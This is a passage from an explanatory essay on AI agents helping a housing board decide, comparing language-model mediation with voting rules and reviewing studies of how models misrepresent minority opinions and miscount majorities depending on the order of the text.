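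In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Uchoa and colleagues that compared mediation by a language model with a voting rule. The study found that mediation can favour marginalised groups, while the voting rule tended to produce higher total utility. Forster and colleagues point out that it tested only one rule, and different rules can give very different results. The study therefore can't show that mediation protects minorities better than voting in general. A board that wanted to protect its worst-off member could adopt a rule that does so openly, and every member could check the result.

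Other evidence suggests that models can underrepresent minority opinions when they summarise what many people have said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarised people's opinions on ten public questions. An automatic judge trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions that differed in content from the rest scored about 0.036 lower on average, compared with a gap of about 0.001 between randomly selected groups of opinions.

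In a separate test, people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them also scored lower, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs. These gaps are modest, but they appeared in every model. They don't contradict the study of mediation, because summarising opinions is a different task from proposing a compromise. They suggest that an agent shouldn't base its decision on its own summary of the members' messages.

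Mediation can also take place among several agents, each representing one person. Forster and colleagues list known problems with such discussions, including a bias towards whichever agent speaks first and dominance by the more articulate agents. They propose that each agent submit a ranked list of options and that a voting rule combine the lists. The agents wouldn't see one another's underlying preferences, which would make strategic voting harder. Forster and colleagues haven't yet tested this proposal, and they still plan to try mediation alongside it, because mediation may take better account of people's reasons.

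The safest way for the board to combine mediation and voting seems to be to mediate first. The agent can suggest an option nobody had considered, such as a cheap temporary repair to the boiler that leaves enough money for the roof. The members then rank it with the others under the rule they have already adopted. The agent can still influence the result through the options it suggests, so it should suggest them before the list closes.

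### When the order of the text changes the answer

The models in Du's study read ten ratings at a time. An agent for a large housing association might have to read 2,000 requests from tenants, 1,100 for heating repairs and 900 for lift repairs. The order of the requests shouldn't affect which kind it reports as more common.

In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of short texts from two groups, such as positive and negative comments, and asked which group was larger. Every list had 1,100 items from one group and 900 from the other. The researchers used only items that two of the models had classified correctly in isolation, and arranged the same items in seven kinds of order. A model that classified each item correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would misidentify the larger group only about once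 in a billion attempts.

Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orders. For Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was about 90 points. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average accuracy at 81.7 per cent, had a gap of 40 points. Two of the fifteen models usually ran out of space before answering, so their figures mean little. The others generally did best when the larger group came first, and more than half of those shown in the main comparison did worst when it was in the middle.

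The models' written reasoning suggests that many of the errors occur because the models consider mainly the start of the list. Chen and colleagues read all 222 available records of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In 72 per cent of them, the model mainly mentioned items from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. If the 900 items from the smaller group come first, such a model never reaches the larger group. Written reasoning can be an incomplete record of what a model does, but this explanation fits the pattern of errors.

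Chen and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions on three models, but none consistently improved accuracy, and large gaps remained. They told the models to consider every item, suggested counting in batches and adding up the results, or let each model write its own instructions first.

The effect was still visible in lists of 100 items, the shortest that Chen and colleagues tested, although the models' reasoning mentioned nearly every item in lists of 100 or 200. The study is therefore much more relevant to an agent that reads a year of group-chat messages than to one that reads three ballots. Du's models made no mistakes when they applied a named rule to ten ratings, which also suggests that this kind of error is less likely for a small board.

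The study of opinion summaries gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions on two topics, and checked whether an opinion's place in the list affected how well the summary represented it. Here, by contrast, the scores went up and down without a consistent trend. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but this test doesn't support that claim.

The two results are compatible. A summary has to mention each common view only once, so a model that skipped much of a well-mixed list could still write a good one, but it has to consider nearly every item to count a majority correctly. The summary study also used only two models and two topics, and its automatic judge agreed only moderately with individual human ratings (a correlation of about 0.48), so the study could easily have missed a small effect of position. Chen and colleagues grouped similar items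 together in most of their orders, which makes skipping part of the list more harmful. Real messages can form similar groups, for example if all the tenants on one staircase write on the same evening.

Order can also matter when a model must meet several requirements. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave models tasks with seven or nine compatible requirements, such as a length limit or a particular language. They judged a kind of requirement harder if models met it less often. Most models did better when the harder requirements came first. With seven requirements in a single message, Llama 3 8B met 53 per cent of them in the easy-to-hard order and 61 per cent in the hard-to-easy order. When the user added the requirements one at a time over several messages, the gap grew to about 25 percentage points for both this model and the larger Llama 3 70B.

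In the hard-to-easy order, Llama 3 8B met the language requirement much more often, but its success with requirements about content fell from 81 to 75 per cent. The study had a single user who wanted everything on the list. If the requirements had come from different board members, the order would have helped some members and hurt others. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

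### Errors in reading and effects of the procedure

A model's sensitivity to the order of text is different from the order-dependence of a voting procedure. Chen and colleagues' question has the same right answer in every order, so a model that changes its answer when the order changes has made a mistake. In the board's majority cycle, the agenda decides which job wins even if every vote is counted correctly. A more accurate model would avoid the mistake, but the agenda would still decide the board's result.

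To tell an agent's mistake from an effect of the procedure, the board can ask what a person applying the same procedure correctly would have found. If that person's result would have stayed the same, the agent misread something. If it would have changed too, the procedure is responsible.

An agent's reasoning can combine the two. Suppose it receives all three members' rankings in one message, with the jobs listed as roof, heating and lift. It finds that a majority prefers the roof to the heating, then that a majority prefers the lift to the roof, and recommends the lift. Both comparisons are correct, but the agent has in effect used the amendment procedure, with the order of the list as its agenda. If the list had been heating, lift, roof, the same steps would have led it to recommend the roof. The agent would look sensitive to text order even though it had read every word correctly.

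None of these experiments would detect this, because Du's cases have only two users, Chen and colleagues' lists have only two groups, and Muses-Bench has fixed priorities. The board could test its own agent by giving it the cycle several times in identical wording, and then changing the order of the members or the jobs. As in Du's study, the repeated runs would show how much variation to expect by chance.

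Chen and colleagues suggest that future systems should process each item separately and combine results that people can check. The board's agent could do this by turning each member's message into a ballot and asking that member to confirm it. An ordinary program could then apply the rule, so the order in which messages arrived would no longer affect the count. The board would still have to choose a suitable rule.
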